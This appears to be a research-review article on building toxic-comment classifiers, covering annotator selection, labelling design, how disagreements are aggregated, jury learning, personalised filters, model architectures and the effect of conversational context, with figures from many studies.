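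On average, the rater pools hardly differed. The control pool's odds of rating a comment as more toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool and did not differ significantly from those of the African American pool. The largest gap was for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.71 times those of the African American pool. All candidates had to score at least 75% on a screening test, which may have made the pools more alike.

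Averages hide disagreements in both directions. On about 12% of comments, the mean ratings of the control pool and either of the other pools differed by at least one point on the four-point scale. Some of these gaps must be chance, because each pool gave only five ratings per comment, and Goyal and colleagues don't report how often two control pools would differ as much. But the gaps on some comments are hard to attribute to chance. Four of the five control annotators called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, and none of the LGBTQ annotators did. Another commenter said that a news story had failed to mention that a killer was black and the victims white, and added "Jus' sayin'". All five African American annotators called this toxic, and none of the control annotators did.

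Goyal and colleagues then trained a model on each pool's labels and tested the three models and Perspective. They report the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen acceptable one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test set | Control model | LGBTQ model | African American model | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences with identity terms | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
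| HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Civil Comments | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The LGBTQ model did best of the three on HateCheck and worst on Civil Comments, while the African American model did the reverse, so neither specialised pool produced a model that was better on both test sets. Perspective, which had far more training data, won easily on Civil Comments but came last on HateCheck. Which model counts as accurate also depends on the judgements of the annotators who labelled each test set. Goyal and colleagues argue that anyone ranking models should also state *according to whom* the best one is best.

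### Can a builder recruit by group?

These findings seem to support hiring annotators from the groups that abuse targets most, but newer analyses give reasons to be careful. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed four datasets, including Kumar's, and point out that earlier work often ignored how ratings cluster by person. If one strict woman rates 50 comments, a simple regression may count her strictness as 50 separate pieces of evidence about women. Their model instead estimates how strict each annotator is and how offensive each comment is in general.

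In the two datasets analysed in full, no demographic trait had a clear effect by itself. Most of the clear effects came from the words in the comments. Some traits mattered in combination with wording. In one dataset, for example, hateful words affected the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger annotators. The patterns varied a lot between datasets.

Group differences may still exist, because one of the two datasets had only 262 annotators and the statistical method is designed to shrink small, uncertain effects toward zero. Kumar's regression doesn't model each person's strictness either, but it allows for extra variation between participants and covers many more people, so its larger odds ratios are probably not an artefact of clustering.

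*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examines polarised comments, on which annotators split into opposing camps. In contrast to Maurer and colleagues, it finds that ethnicity helps to explain the split in all but one of its datasets, and that gender is a consistent source of polarisation. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Maurer and colleagues mainly found no group that was stricter *in general*. Two groups can be equally strict overall and still split over a remark about a killer's race, as Goyal's annotators did.

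Predicting how one annotator will judge a post is even harder. Maurer and colleagues list three studies in which demographic information improved such predictions and two that found no convincing evidence that it did. A model in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) allows for both outcomes by first estimating how the crowd would judge a post, then using the annotator's profile to shift the estimate up, down or not at all.

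A builder would therefore do better to match annotators to comments than to fill quotas across the whole dataset. LGBTQ annotators have something to add on a comment about gay people, and probably much less on an insult between two football fans. Even then, one gay annotator can't speak for the rest. Sap and colleagues found that annotators' beliefs predict their ratings better than race does, but selecting annotators by belief comes close to choosing the labels in advance. A builder who already knows which opinion the labels should reflect can instead write it as a rule for every annotator to apply.

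### Asking for an opinion or giving a rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that builders should choose between descriptive and prescriptive labelling before they collect any labels. In descriptive labelling, annotators give their own view, while in prescriptive labelling they apply a written rule, whatever they think of it.

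Annotators asked for their personal opinion may disagree about whether the comment about the climate that ends "If you think differently you're an idiot" is toxic, and their disagreement is information about how readers differ. Under a rule that bans only insults against named participants, every annotator should allow the comment, including those who find it offensive, so disagreement means that somebody has made a mistake or that the rule has a gap.

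To test the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Each group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

- The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and reached a kappa of 0.20.
- The second group had to decide whether a post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to help them. Their kappa was 0.78.
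- The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition. Their kappa was 0.15.

A short definition was thus no better than none, and people who had one seem to have fallen back on their own views. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), Hou likewise reports that explicit criteria produced higher agreement than the descriptive instructions behind earlier datasets, though this was agreement between people and language models. High agreement doesn't make a rule good, because people can apply a bad rule consistently, but outsiders can read the rule and object to it.

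A platform that enforces its own policy needs prescriptive labels, because users should get the same decision whoever labelled the training data. It also has to pay for the guidelines and for annotators with time to learn them. A version of Facebook's guidelines that leaked in 2021 ran to 300 pages. Descriptive labels suit a researcher who studies what people find hateful, or a tool like Tune that lets readers choose what to see. These labels need a pool of annotators that resembles the readers, and Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing the full range of beliefs about a single comment takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators.

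Perspective mixes the two approaches. Its annotators had a one-sentence definition, eight examples and a test with correct answers, which suggests that they were meant to apply a rule. But the definition left them to judge what is "rude" or "unreasonable", and Jigsaw presented the scores as a forecast of how readers would react, so the labels also resemble survey responses. Röttger and colleagues warn that such mixed datasets neither capture a clear range of opinions nor reflect one consistently applied standard. A newsroom that uses the score to enforce its rules or to learn what its readers think gets crowd workers' impressions of rudeness instead.

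### The layout of the task

Even with the same instructions and similar annotators, the design of the labelling screen can change the result. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 Americans label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, randomly assigning each person to one of five layouts. One layout showed both questions on a single screen, and annotators ticked whatever applied. Two showed the questions on consecutive screens, in one order or the other. In the last two, annotators answered one question for all their tweets, then went through them again for the other.

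On the single screen, 51.6% of ratings were positive for offensive language and 26.8% for hate speech, the lowest rates of any layout. The highest were 59.0% and 33.5%. Annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, since people who answer surveys often settle for the first answer that seems good enough. Annotators also found more offensive language when they labelled all their tweets for it first than when they did so second, possibly because they were tired by the second round.

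The differences carried over into the models. Kern and colleagues trained a classifier on the labels from each layout and compared the classifiers' predictions for offensive language using Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 means perfect agreement. The classifiers from the four split layouts agreed closely with each other, at 0.86 to 0.90, but the single-screen classifier agreed with them only at 0.68 to 0.75. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on offensive and on inoffensive tweets, was 0.77, against 0.79 to 0.80 for the others. A builder could avoid this modest loss by adding a second screen. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) tests seven language models on the same tweets in twelve task designs and finds that they are sensitive to design too.

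Developers also choose whether to show annotators the conversation around a comment. According to Jigsaw's summary of its research, context can make a comment seem more or less toxic and reverses a significant share of labels. However, giving classifiers the context did not improve their performance.

Layout can matter as much as a large change in who does the labelling. Suppose again that LGBTQ+ participants in Kumar's study would call 41% of comments toxic and the other participants 30%. Raising the LGBTQ+ share of the pool from 16% to 50% would then increase the overall share of toxic ratings from about 32% to 36%. Changing the layout in Kern's study moved the share of positive labels by about seven points without changing who was recruited. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ. It also covers only averages, and the choice of annotators can still reverse the label on a comment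 about gay people.

### Experts, volunteers and the cost of the work

Experts can recognise abuse that a casual reader would miss. Goyal and colleagues report Waseem's finding that crowd workers were more likely than feminist and antiracist activists to wrongly label content as racist or sexist. But experts' labels can still lead to bias. A classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained on expert labels flagged tweets in language associated with Black users as sexist nearly twice as often as tweets in language associated with white users. Experts are also expensive and hard to find in large numbers. Volunteers cost less and may know a community well, but people who feel strongly about abuse are more likely to sign up.

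Crowd work is cheap partly because the pay is low. Kumar and colleagues paid $1 for a task that took a median of 13 minutes, or about $4.60 an hour, when the US federal minimum wage was $7.25. Kern and colleagues paid more than the federal minimum, and the company that recruited Goyal's annotators told the researchers it paid at least the local minimum wage.

Hiring annotators from groups targeted by abuse also means paying them to read abuse about themselves. Goyal and colleagues told annotators that they had been assigned to pools by identity, and offered a chatroom where they could support each other. They also capped the share of comments with a Perspective score above 0.6 at 30%. That cap limits exposure to open insults more effectively than exposure to polite contempt, which Perspective often scores low.

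## What should be done when annotators disagree?

Suppose ten annotators read the same comment and four of them call it toxic. The builder must turn these votes into a target, the number that training pushes the model's score toward. Majority vote sets the target at 0, the same as if nobody had called the comment toxic. A soft label sets it at 0.4, the share of annotators who did. A site for children might set it at 1 whenever at least one annotator calls a comment toxic.

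### What score the model learns

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a measure of how far the scores are from the targets. For a comment with target y and score p, the loss is

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

and it is smallest when p equals y. For the comment in the example, three possible scores produce these losses:

| Rule | Target | Loss at score 0.1 | Loss at score 0.4 | Loss at score 0.9 |
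|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 2.30 |
| Soft label | 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 1.42 |
| Any objection | 1 | 2.30 | 0.92 | 0.11 |

If this were the only comment, the model would learn a score of 0, 0.4 or 1. In practice, it gives similar comments similar scores, and the best score for a group of similar comments is the average of their targets. Suppose 40% of all possible annotators would object to each comment in such a group, and a different ten people label each one. Soft labels would still average 0.4. Under majority vote, about 17% of the comments would happen to draw six or more objectors, so the model would learn a score of 0.17. Under the any-objection rule, 99% would draw at least one, so the model would learn 0.99.

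The any-objection rule also becomes stricter as more annotators review each comment. If one person in twenty would object to a comment, it has a 23% chance of being labeled toxic with five annotators and a 40% chance with ten.

Training on soft labels lets a site change its cutoff later. If the model gives a comment a score of 0.4, the comment stays up at a cutoff of 0.5, just as it would under majority vote. It would come down at a cutoff of 0.3, which the site might choose for a forum where many members have been harassed. Majority labels discard much of the information needed for that choice.

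### Mistakes, ambiguity and values

When four out of ten annotators label a comment toxic, the split can have very different causes. The four may have been tired and misread "I'd kill for your recipe" as a threat. The comment may have been "Well done, genius", which is praise or mockery depending on a conversation the annotators weren't shown. Or it may have said that women belong at home, which four annotators considered an insult and six an opinion. The builder should correct the misreading and could probably settle the ambiguity by showing annotators the conversation. Neither remedy would resolve the third disagreement, because all ten annotators understood the comment.

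*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) similarly divides the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators. It is hard to tell from the votes alone which of these caused a disagreement. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, includes an attempt to sort disagreements by hand into annotation errors, cases where both answers were correct, disagreements that followed from an earlier one, and other cases. The researchers often found the sorting difficult.

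Quality checks can help show whether annotators disagree because some are careless. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labelled them as sexist or not. The researchers mixed in comments that had a clear answer, and every annotator labelled at least 95% of these correctly. When old comments came up again, annotators repeated their earlier judgement 93% of the time on average. Yet one Moroccan annotator called 33% of comments sexist and another 55%. Carelessness is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The two probably had different thresholds for calling a comment sexist, although the hidden comments were too clear to show how consistent anyone was on borderline comments.

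Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for annotation errors in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three annotators labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. In 58% of cases where one annotator chose "hateful" and another chose "offensive", more than half of the words highlighted by either were highlighted by both. These pairs had apparently noticed the same thing and judged it differently. But the researchers acknowledge that, with only three annotators per post, a 2–1 split could still come from one person's mistake.

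Majority vote removes all of these disagreements, which helps if the four objectors made a mistake but loses useful information if they didn't. A soft label keeps the disagreements but combines them into one number, so the model is trained on the same 0.4 whether the objectors misread the comment or had different values from the other annotators.

### Do soft labels improve the classifier?

*Distributions In, Distributions Out*, a 2025 paper on soft-label training, argues that when annotators systematically disagree, the spread of their votes describes the comment better than any single label. The measured benefits of soft labels are smaller than one might expect from this argument.

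Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models on majority labels, on soft labels and on each annotator's labels separately. Averaged over the dialects, the F1 against the majority label was between 0.751 and 0.755 for all three methods. Soft labels mostly moved the scores toward the middle for all comments, which usually brought them closer to the actual vote shares on comments that had divided the annotators but further away on comments that hadn't.

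The best model in one study had an AUC of only 0.67 for telling disputed comments from unanimous ones, and a simple model based on word counts reached about 0.60. This limits how useful soft labels are for deciding which comments a moderator should check.

On HateXplain, Muhumuza and colleagues found an accuracy of about 80% on posts where the annotators agreed and 58% where they didn't, whether the model was trained on majority labels or soft labels. They conclude that the problem has to be addressed earlier, when the labelling is designed. But 58% is less of a failure than it seems, because their test counts a prediction as correct only if it matches the majority label. On a 2–1 split, even one of the post's own annotators, picked at random, would match that label only two times in three. Soft labels did make the model less confident in its wrong answers on posts that split annotators between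 "hateful" and "offensive", lowering its average confidence from 0.71 to 0.65.

When each comment has only a few votes, another option is to train on one randomly drawn vote per comment in each pass through the data, as described in *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026). On average, this minimises the same loss as training on soft labels. It worked better than soft labels when there were few votes per example, but the test used images, and comments may behave differently.

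The two Bielik Guard models, small Polish classifiers that screen text such as prompts to language models, are a recent example of training on soft labels. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 texts, with an average of seven to eight ratings per text. The models learned to predict the percentage of a text's raters who had put it in each of five categories, including hate, vulgarity and self-harm. The builders wanted to let users of the models choose the cutoff.

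They deliberately report no agreement statistics, arguing that these assume a single correct label. This isn't very convincing, because a statistic such as kappa can describe how much people agree whether or not a correct answer exists. Without such a statistic, outsiders can't easily see how divided the volunteers were.

Wróbel and colleagues also needed yes-or-no labels to test the models. They counted a text as hateful if at least 60% of volunteers had said so, but counted a model as flagging it at a score of 0.5 or more. If four out of seven volunteers call a text hateful, the vote share is 0.57, so the text is labeled not hateful, and a model that predicted the share perfectly would be marked wrong for flagging it. Hate had the lowest F1 of the five categories in both models, at 0.63 and 0.67. The researchers attribute this to the subjectivity of hate speech, but the mismatched cutoffs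 may have contributed.

### Predicting each annotator separately

A model can also learn which annotators object to which content. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that majority vote can produce inconsistent labels even if every annotator is consistent. If two posts contain the same phrase but go to different annotators, one majority may find the phrase hateful while the other doesn't, and the model is then trained on contradictory labels.

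Their solution uses one language model for all annotators, which turns the comment into a list of numbers, and a separate output layer for each annotator, which turns those numbers into a prediction of that person's vote. During training, a comment adjusts only the output layers of the people who labelled it, but everyone's labels improve the shared model. For the comment in the example, an accurate model would predict which four annotators voted toxic and which six voted acceptable. The builder can still take the majority of the predicted votes.

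The researchers tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. Taking the majority of the predicted votes gave an F1 of 59.5 out of 100, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. Precision rose from 50% to 59%, but recall fell from 69% to 60%. Part of the gain may therefore come from flagging fewer posts, which raising the majority-label model's threshold could also have achieved. Training took 22 minutes, compared with 20 for the majority-label model. Training a separate model for each annotator took 158 minutes and gave worse results.

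The predicted votes also provide a measure of uncertainty. If t of n predicted votes are toxic, their variance is

variance = t(n − t)/n²

Four votes out of ten give a variance of 0.24, just below the maximum of 0.25. On the Gab posts, the average variance was 0.17 when the model got the majority label wrong and 0.05 when it got it right, so a site could send high-variance comments to a moderator. Bazaid and Zubiaga had much less success finding disputed comments this way. Their annotators each labelled fewer comments, and their dataset was built to include many sexist comments, which leaves fewer easy cases.

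Predicting each annotator's labels separately mainly preserves disagreement that comes from differences in values. A model can learn that one annotator objects to every joke about women, but it can't learn to predict random mistakes. The method only partly preserves disagreement over ambiguous comments, because the same annotator might read "Well done, genius" as praise one day and as a sneer the next, which leaves no personal pattern to learn.

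The method needs many labels from each person. The Gab annotators labelled an average of about 4,800 posts each. In a second dataset, on emotions, 29 of the 82 annotators labelled fewer than 1,000 posts, and the method beat majority labels on only two of six emotions. With those annotators removed, it beat them on four, though the differences were small. A model trained on a crowdsourced dataset like Jigsaw's, with thousands of annotators, would need thousands of output layers. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest grouping annotators who tend to agree, an approach that *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) takes up. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also warn that a model of someone's opinions about hate speech may threaten that person's privacy.

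### Jury learning

Once a model can predict individual votes, somebody has to decide whose votes count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, hand this decision to the people who run the site. Their system works in four steps:

1. The model predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate a new comment. Like a service that recommends films, it combines what it knows about the comment, the person's earlier ratings and the groups the person belongs to.
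2. The site chooses the make-up of a jury, for example twelve seats with six women and six men, or four seats for LGBTQ+ annotators.
3. The software fills the seats at random with annotators who fit the description and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this with 100 different juries.
4. The median of the 100 averages becomes the verdict.

A site can change the makeup of the jury to suit the subject of a comment, for example by giving women more seats when the comment is about women. The software can also search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict.

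An invented case shows how much the second step can matter. Suppose 20% of group A and 70% of group B call a comment toxic. If b is the share of seats that go to group B, the expected share of toxic votes is

0.2(1 − b) + 0.7b = 0.2 + 0.5b

A pool of annotators that is 80% group A gives the comment a toxicity score of 0.30. A jury with equal numbers from each group gives 0.45, and a jury that is three-quarters group B gives 0.575. With a threshold of 0.5, the comment is removed only in the last case, even though each group's ratings are the same in all three. With a jury of twelve, the comment is removed only if at least eight members are from group B.

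An equal jury sides with A here, even though it may look like the neutral choice. Whether that is right depends on what the comment says and whom it affects, not on the arithmetic. But the arithmetic does show that a builder who recruits whoever is available, and gets a pool that is 80% A, has also chosen how much weight each group's judgments get.

Gordon and colleagues tested jury learning on the ratings from Kumar's survey, coded from 0 to 4. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier, which predicts the same rating for every annotator. A version that used only people's groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modeling people as individuals. The ordinary classifier did especially badly for Black annotators, with an average error of 1.12, which jury learning reduced to 0.65. For 550 real panels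 of ten annotators, the error in predicting the panel's average rating fell from 0.41 to 0.27.

The researchers then asked volunteer moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform, and were able to analyse those designed by 16 moderators. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. On average, the juries reversed 14% of the ordinary classifier's decisions about whether a comment was toxic. The comments whose verdict changed tended to be more divisive, with two annotators disagreeing about them 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest.

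The moderators' choices may not account for all of the 14%. The juries ran on a more accurate model than the ordinary classifier, so some decisions might have changed even with a jury that matched the original pool. Gordon and colleagues don't report that comparison, and they didn't test whether the members of a real community would prefer the new decisions.

Jury learning preserves annotators' differences in values until the verdict and shows how much weight each side gets. But Gordon and colleagues warn of an "abdication of responsibility", in which a platform blames the jury for an unpopular decision even though the platform chose the jurors. They recommend that platforms publish the make-up of their juries.

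### A classifier for each reader

A personalised classifier avoids the need for a single verdict by predicting how a particular reader would judge a comment and hiding it from that reader alone. It can rank comments differently for different readers, such as one who minds attacks on religion but not swearing, whereas the personal thresholds that Kumar and colleagues tried only move a cutoff along a ranking that everyone shares.

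Moscato, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalization up to a Point*, trained such a model on Kumar's data, with about 24 labelled comments per person. Its F1 against people's own labels was 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a model trained on majority labels. The gain is real but fairly small, and few users would label 24 unpleasant comments. In *Agent-Based User-Adaptive Filtering for Categorized Harassing Communication* (2026), filters that learned from each user's choices did better than a baseline that hid everything or nothing, depending on what that user mostly chose.

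*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains. Its system gives a language model a profile of the reader's sensitivity to things like insults and violence, and has it judge each comment from several expert viewpoints. Across 100 profiles, each based on 10 to 25 labels, the system scored an F1 of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 61.8 for a universal filter. In a separate test on labels held back from the profiles, it did better than the universal filter after only two labels.

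The universal filter was a weak baseline, though. An ordinary classifier called BERTweet had scored 80.5 on the same dataset in earlier research, although the two figures may not rest on the same test labels. The main test also covered 1,702 labels, or about 17 per profile, which is roughly as many as each person had given. It therefore probably reused labels from which the researchers had built the profiles. The system missed only two of the 752 comments that people found hateful, but it wrongly flagged 311 of the 950 that they found acceptable, or about a third, which might well lead readers to switch it off.

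Even an accurate personal filter only changes what its user sees. Suppose someone posts a woman's address and urges others to "pay her a visit". Her filter hides the post from her, but people who might act on it can still see it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' results on Facebook suggest that hiding a comment from selected readers may also do little to reduce later rule-breaking.

Moscato and colleagues show that the most tolerant readers are a particular problem for personalised models. They found 155 annotators, about 4% of the total, who usually accepted comments that most others considered hateful. On HateCheck's clear examples of hate speech, personalised models caught 87% for other annotators but only 42% for this group, so the people most likely to approve of a threat would also be the most likely to see it. The majority model caught 94%, though it also flagged many harmless test cases.

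They add a common minimum by letting a language model block comments that a personal filter would allow, using a policy prompt based on the European Union's definition of illegal hate speech. This caught much more of the hate speech in HateCheck, while the average fit with people's own labels changed by less than 1%. HateCheck is only an approximate test for illegal speech, since nobody had labelled it for legality. Gajewska and colleagues also want the platform to enforce a baseline, partly because personal filters shift the work of moderation onto people already exhausted by abuse. They propose letting readers subscribe to a profile maintained by a trusted organisation, so that readers don't have to do the labelling themselves.

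### The case for majority vote

A site needs a common minimum standard, and majority vote is a reasonable way to label examples for it. It gives everyone the same rule, which matters when the site has to explain to a writer why it removed a comment. It works with a few votes per comment, needs no record of annotators' race or politics, and reduced accuracy little or not at all in Bazaid and Zubiaga's experiments.

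Majority voting also removes mistakes well. In the same study, individual annotators got between 95% and 100% of the hidden test comments right, while the majority vote of three annotators got all 450 right. Majority voting therefore suits prescriptive labels, where outvoting dissenters does little harm once the builder has checked the written rule for gaps.

Critics object that majority vote systematically silences minorities. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that majority vote typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective. This can happen when few annotators in the pool recognise an insult, as in the two-group example. But outvoted annotators don't always represent a minority group. Majority vote also overrules the 4% of annotators who see nothing wrong with open hatred, and few critics would want a classifier to give them more weight.

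The objection to majority labels is much stronger when annotators give personal opinions, as Perspective's largely did, because the builder asks people how they react and then discards the minority's answers. Soft labels are the easiest improvement, and separate predictions are worth the extra data if the site wants to know who objects. The individual votes can't be recovered from a majority label, so storing them lets a builder try all of these methods later.

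## How is the model trained, and what does its score mean?

Before collecting any votes, a builder has to choose which comments the annotators will see. If the comments are chosen at random, most of the money goes on labeling harmless ones, because toxic comments are so rare. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, had crowd workers label 10,000 randomly chosen comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, with three votes for each, and found 59 toxic ones, too few to teach a model the variety of human abuse.

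Because personal attacks are rare in a random sample, Wulczyn and colleagues added a second sample of comments from users blocked for such attacks, taking five comments from around each block. The random sample contained about 340 attacks, while the 78,126 comments from blocked users contained about 13,200. To find that many by random sampling, they would have had to label about 1.5 million comments, ten times each. They also searched the pages' edit history instead of the current pages, because Wikipedia's editors usually delete attacks quickly.

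However, blocks are a biased guide to abuse. The researchers estimate that fewer than a fifth of the attacks on Wikipedia in 2015 led to a warning or a block within a week, and that the chance rose with the number of attacks a user had made. The second sample therefore contains too many repeat offenders, and probably too much open abuse compared with subtle contempt. Searching for keywords causes a similar problem, because a search for slurs finds few examples of abuse without them.

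The Civil Comments dataset comes from a commenting platform that released its archive when it closed in 2017. The comments were written by news readers rather than encyclopedia editors, and they weren't selected for being posted close to the time a user was blocked. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), 8% of them are toxic. Annotators also labeled about 450,000 of the comments with the identities they mention, which later allowed researchers to test classifiers for bias on real comments.

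Accounts differ on how many annotators labelled each comment. The benchmark paper reports that ten annotators saw each comment, and that some comments had more than a hundred. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) finds that 66% of comments have only four. With four votes, a soft label can take only five values. Yue counts a comment as toxic if at least half the votes are toxic, so a tie counts as toxic.

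### How many annotators is a model worth?

Wulczyn and colleagues wanted their classifier to stand in for crowd workers on 63 million comments, so they tested how large a panel of workers it could replace. They collected 20 votes on each of 8,000 comments. They randomly set aside ten of each comment's votes as the truth, then used one to ten of the remaining votes to predict it. They compared these predictions with the model's score and averaged the results over 25 random splits.

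| Predictor | AUC | Rank correlation with the vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 annotator | 0.885 | 0.536 |
| 3 annotators | 0.955 | 0.648 |
| 5 annotators | 0.971 | 0.683 |
| 10 annotators | 0.985 | 0.711 |
| Model | 0.972 | 0.660 |

The researchers concluded that the model was as good as three annotators, and on AUC it matched five. The comparison slightly favors the model, because a panel of three can give a comment only four possible scores and leaves many comments tied, while the model can rank nearly all of them. Half the test comments came from the blocked users' sample, so attacks were far more common than on an ordinary page. The labels treated as correct in this test were the judgments of other crowd workers. Wulczyn and colleagues acknowledge that they knew little about their 4,053 annotators, whose idea of a personal attack may differ from that of Wikipedia's editors.

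### From word counts to characters

The simplest classifiers count words. During training, each word gets a weight that is positive if the word is more common in toxic comments and negative if it is more common in acceptable ones. The model adds up the weights of the words in a comment, plus a constant b, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + sum of weights))

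Suppose b is −4, "you" has a weight of 0.5 and "idiot" a weight of 5. "You idiot" then adds up to 1.5, which gives a score of 0.82. If "thank" has a weight of −2, "Thank you, idiot" scores only 0.38. These weights are invented, but Wulczyn and colleagues mention "thank" as an important feature of their classifier. A word-count model detects familiar insults with little computation, and anyone can inspect its weights to see why a comment scored high. But it ignores word order, apart from short phrases that the builder counts as units, and it cannot recognise "You have the brain of a houseplant" as an insult.

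A model that counts whole words also misses "idi0t". Wulczyn and colleagues therefore tried counting runs of one to five characters, so that "idi0t" still shares "idi" with "idiot". With majority labels, this raised the AUC of their simplest model from 0.946 to 0.962. Training on vote shares instead of majority labels raised the AUC in all four combinations of model and text unit (words or characters) they tried. Their best model, a small neural network trained on character runs and vote shares, reached 0.966.

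The next generation of models represented each word as a list of numbers, called a word vector. Words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors, so a model that has learned from comments containing "fool" can also respond to "imbecile", even if "imbecile" never appears in the training comments. A neural network then processes the vectors in order. One common type, the bidirectional LSTM, processes them both forwards and backwards, which helps it distinguish "you are an idiot" from "you are not an idiot". The main weakness of these models is that a word starts with the same vector in every sentence, whether "sick" is praise for a guitar solo or an insult to a person.

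BERT, which Google released in 2018, gives each word a representation that depends on the rest of the sentence. Google first trained it on 3.3 billion words of general text. A builder then adds an output layer and continues training the model on labelled comments, a step called fine-tuning. Because the model has already learned a lot about English, it needs fewer labelled comments and copes better with negation and with words that have several meanings. It still can't detect an insult that depends on something outside the text, such as a private joke or an earlier argument.

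Newer models improve on word counts less than one might expect when hatred is explicit. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) compares several generations of models on the same data. On posts from the far-right forum Stormfront, a word-count method was 89.7% accurate, and the best model, OpenAI's open-weight language model gpt-oss-20b, was 93.2% accurate. On conversations from Gab and Reddit, the word-count method was more accurate (88.9%) than one of the language models, Gemma-7B (85.6%). On a harder collection called Hate Corpus, the word-count method was 65.5% accurate and gpt-oss-20b was 75.7% accurate.

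Perspective's later models returned to reading text as characters. BERT splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which can turn "idi0t" into fragments with no obvious connection to "idiot". The model that Lees and colleagues at Google described in 2022 takes characters as input and learns during training how to group them. It can therefore handle disguised spellings and comments that mix languages without a separate vocabulary for each language. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it covered 18 languages and Jigsaw trained it on 38 million records. They also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, so an insult at the end of a long comment had no effect on the score. This limit was undocumented, and no change to the model's architecture can fix it.

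Jigsaw stopped admitting new users to Perspective in February 2026. Builders can still download BERT-type classifiers, which need little computing power, but many are turning to general-purpose language models. All seven language models that Yue tested made a new kind of error, too often flagging comments that contain "you". Yue had Claude Haiku 5.5 judge 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments, using the same question that the human annotators had answered. Among comments that the annotators had considered acceptable, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human annotator, judged against the majority of the other annotators, flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but accepted the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

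### When the previous comment changes the label

Most annotators and classifiers get a comment without the conversation around it. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, give the example of the reply "Keep the hell out", which sounds hostile on its own but answers the question "What was the title of that 'hell out' movie?"

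Such cases seem to be uncommon. Pavlopoulos and colleagues gave 250 Wikipedia comments to two groups of crowd workers, one of which also saw the previous comment and the thread title. The majority label differed for 13 comments (5.2%), of which nine became toxic with context and four became acceptable. Xenos and colleagues showed 10,000 Civil Comments posts to five new annotators, together with the previous post, and compared their votes with the original ones. The yes-or-no label stayed the same for 94.7% of posts. The share of annotators who called the post toxic fell for 24% of posts and rose for about 10%, but some of this is surely noise, since different people voted the second time and there were fewer votes.

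Context had a much larger effect on tweets. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) had crowd workers label 8,018 replies with the earlier tweets in view. About three months later, the same pool of workers labelled the replies without that context. Workers called 18% of the tweets abusive without context and 10% with it. Swearing accounts for much of the difference. The association between profanity and abuse labels, on a scale where 1 means the two always occur together, was 0.77 without context and 0.39 with it. Workers who could see the conversation often recognised that two friends were joking.

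The number of tweets that workers called abusive fell by 42% when there was one earlier tweet in the thread and by 56% when there were six or more. The effect may be exaggerated, because Twitter and its users had probably deleted the worst abuse and left the banter before Menini and colleagues collected the threads. By then, fewer than 40% of the abusive tweets in the original dataset were still online, compared with 55% of the others.

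So context made Wikipedia comments look worse and tweets look better. A simple explanation is that the samples started with different numbers of toxic posts. Without context, annotators had called only 11 of the 250 Wikipedia comments toxic, so at most 11 could change to non-toxic, while 239 could change to toxic. Menini and colleagues started with 1,472 abusive tweets, many of them full of swear words, so many more could change to non-abusive.

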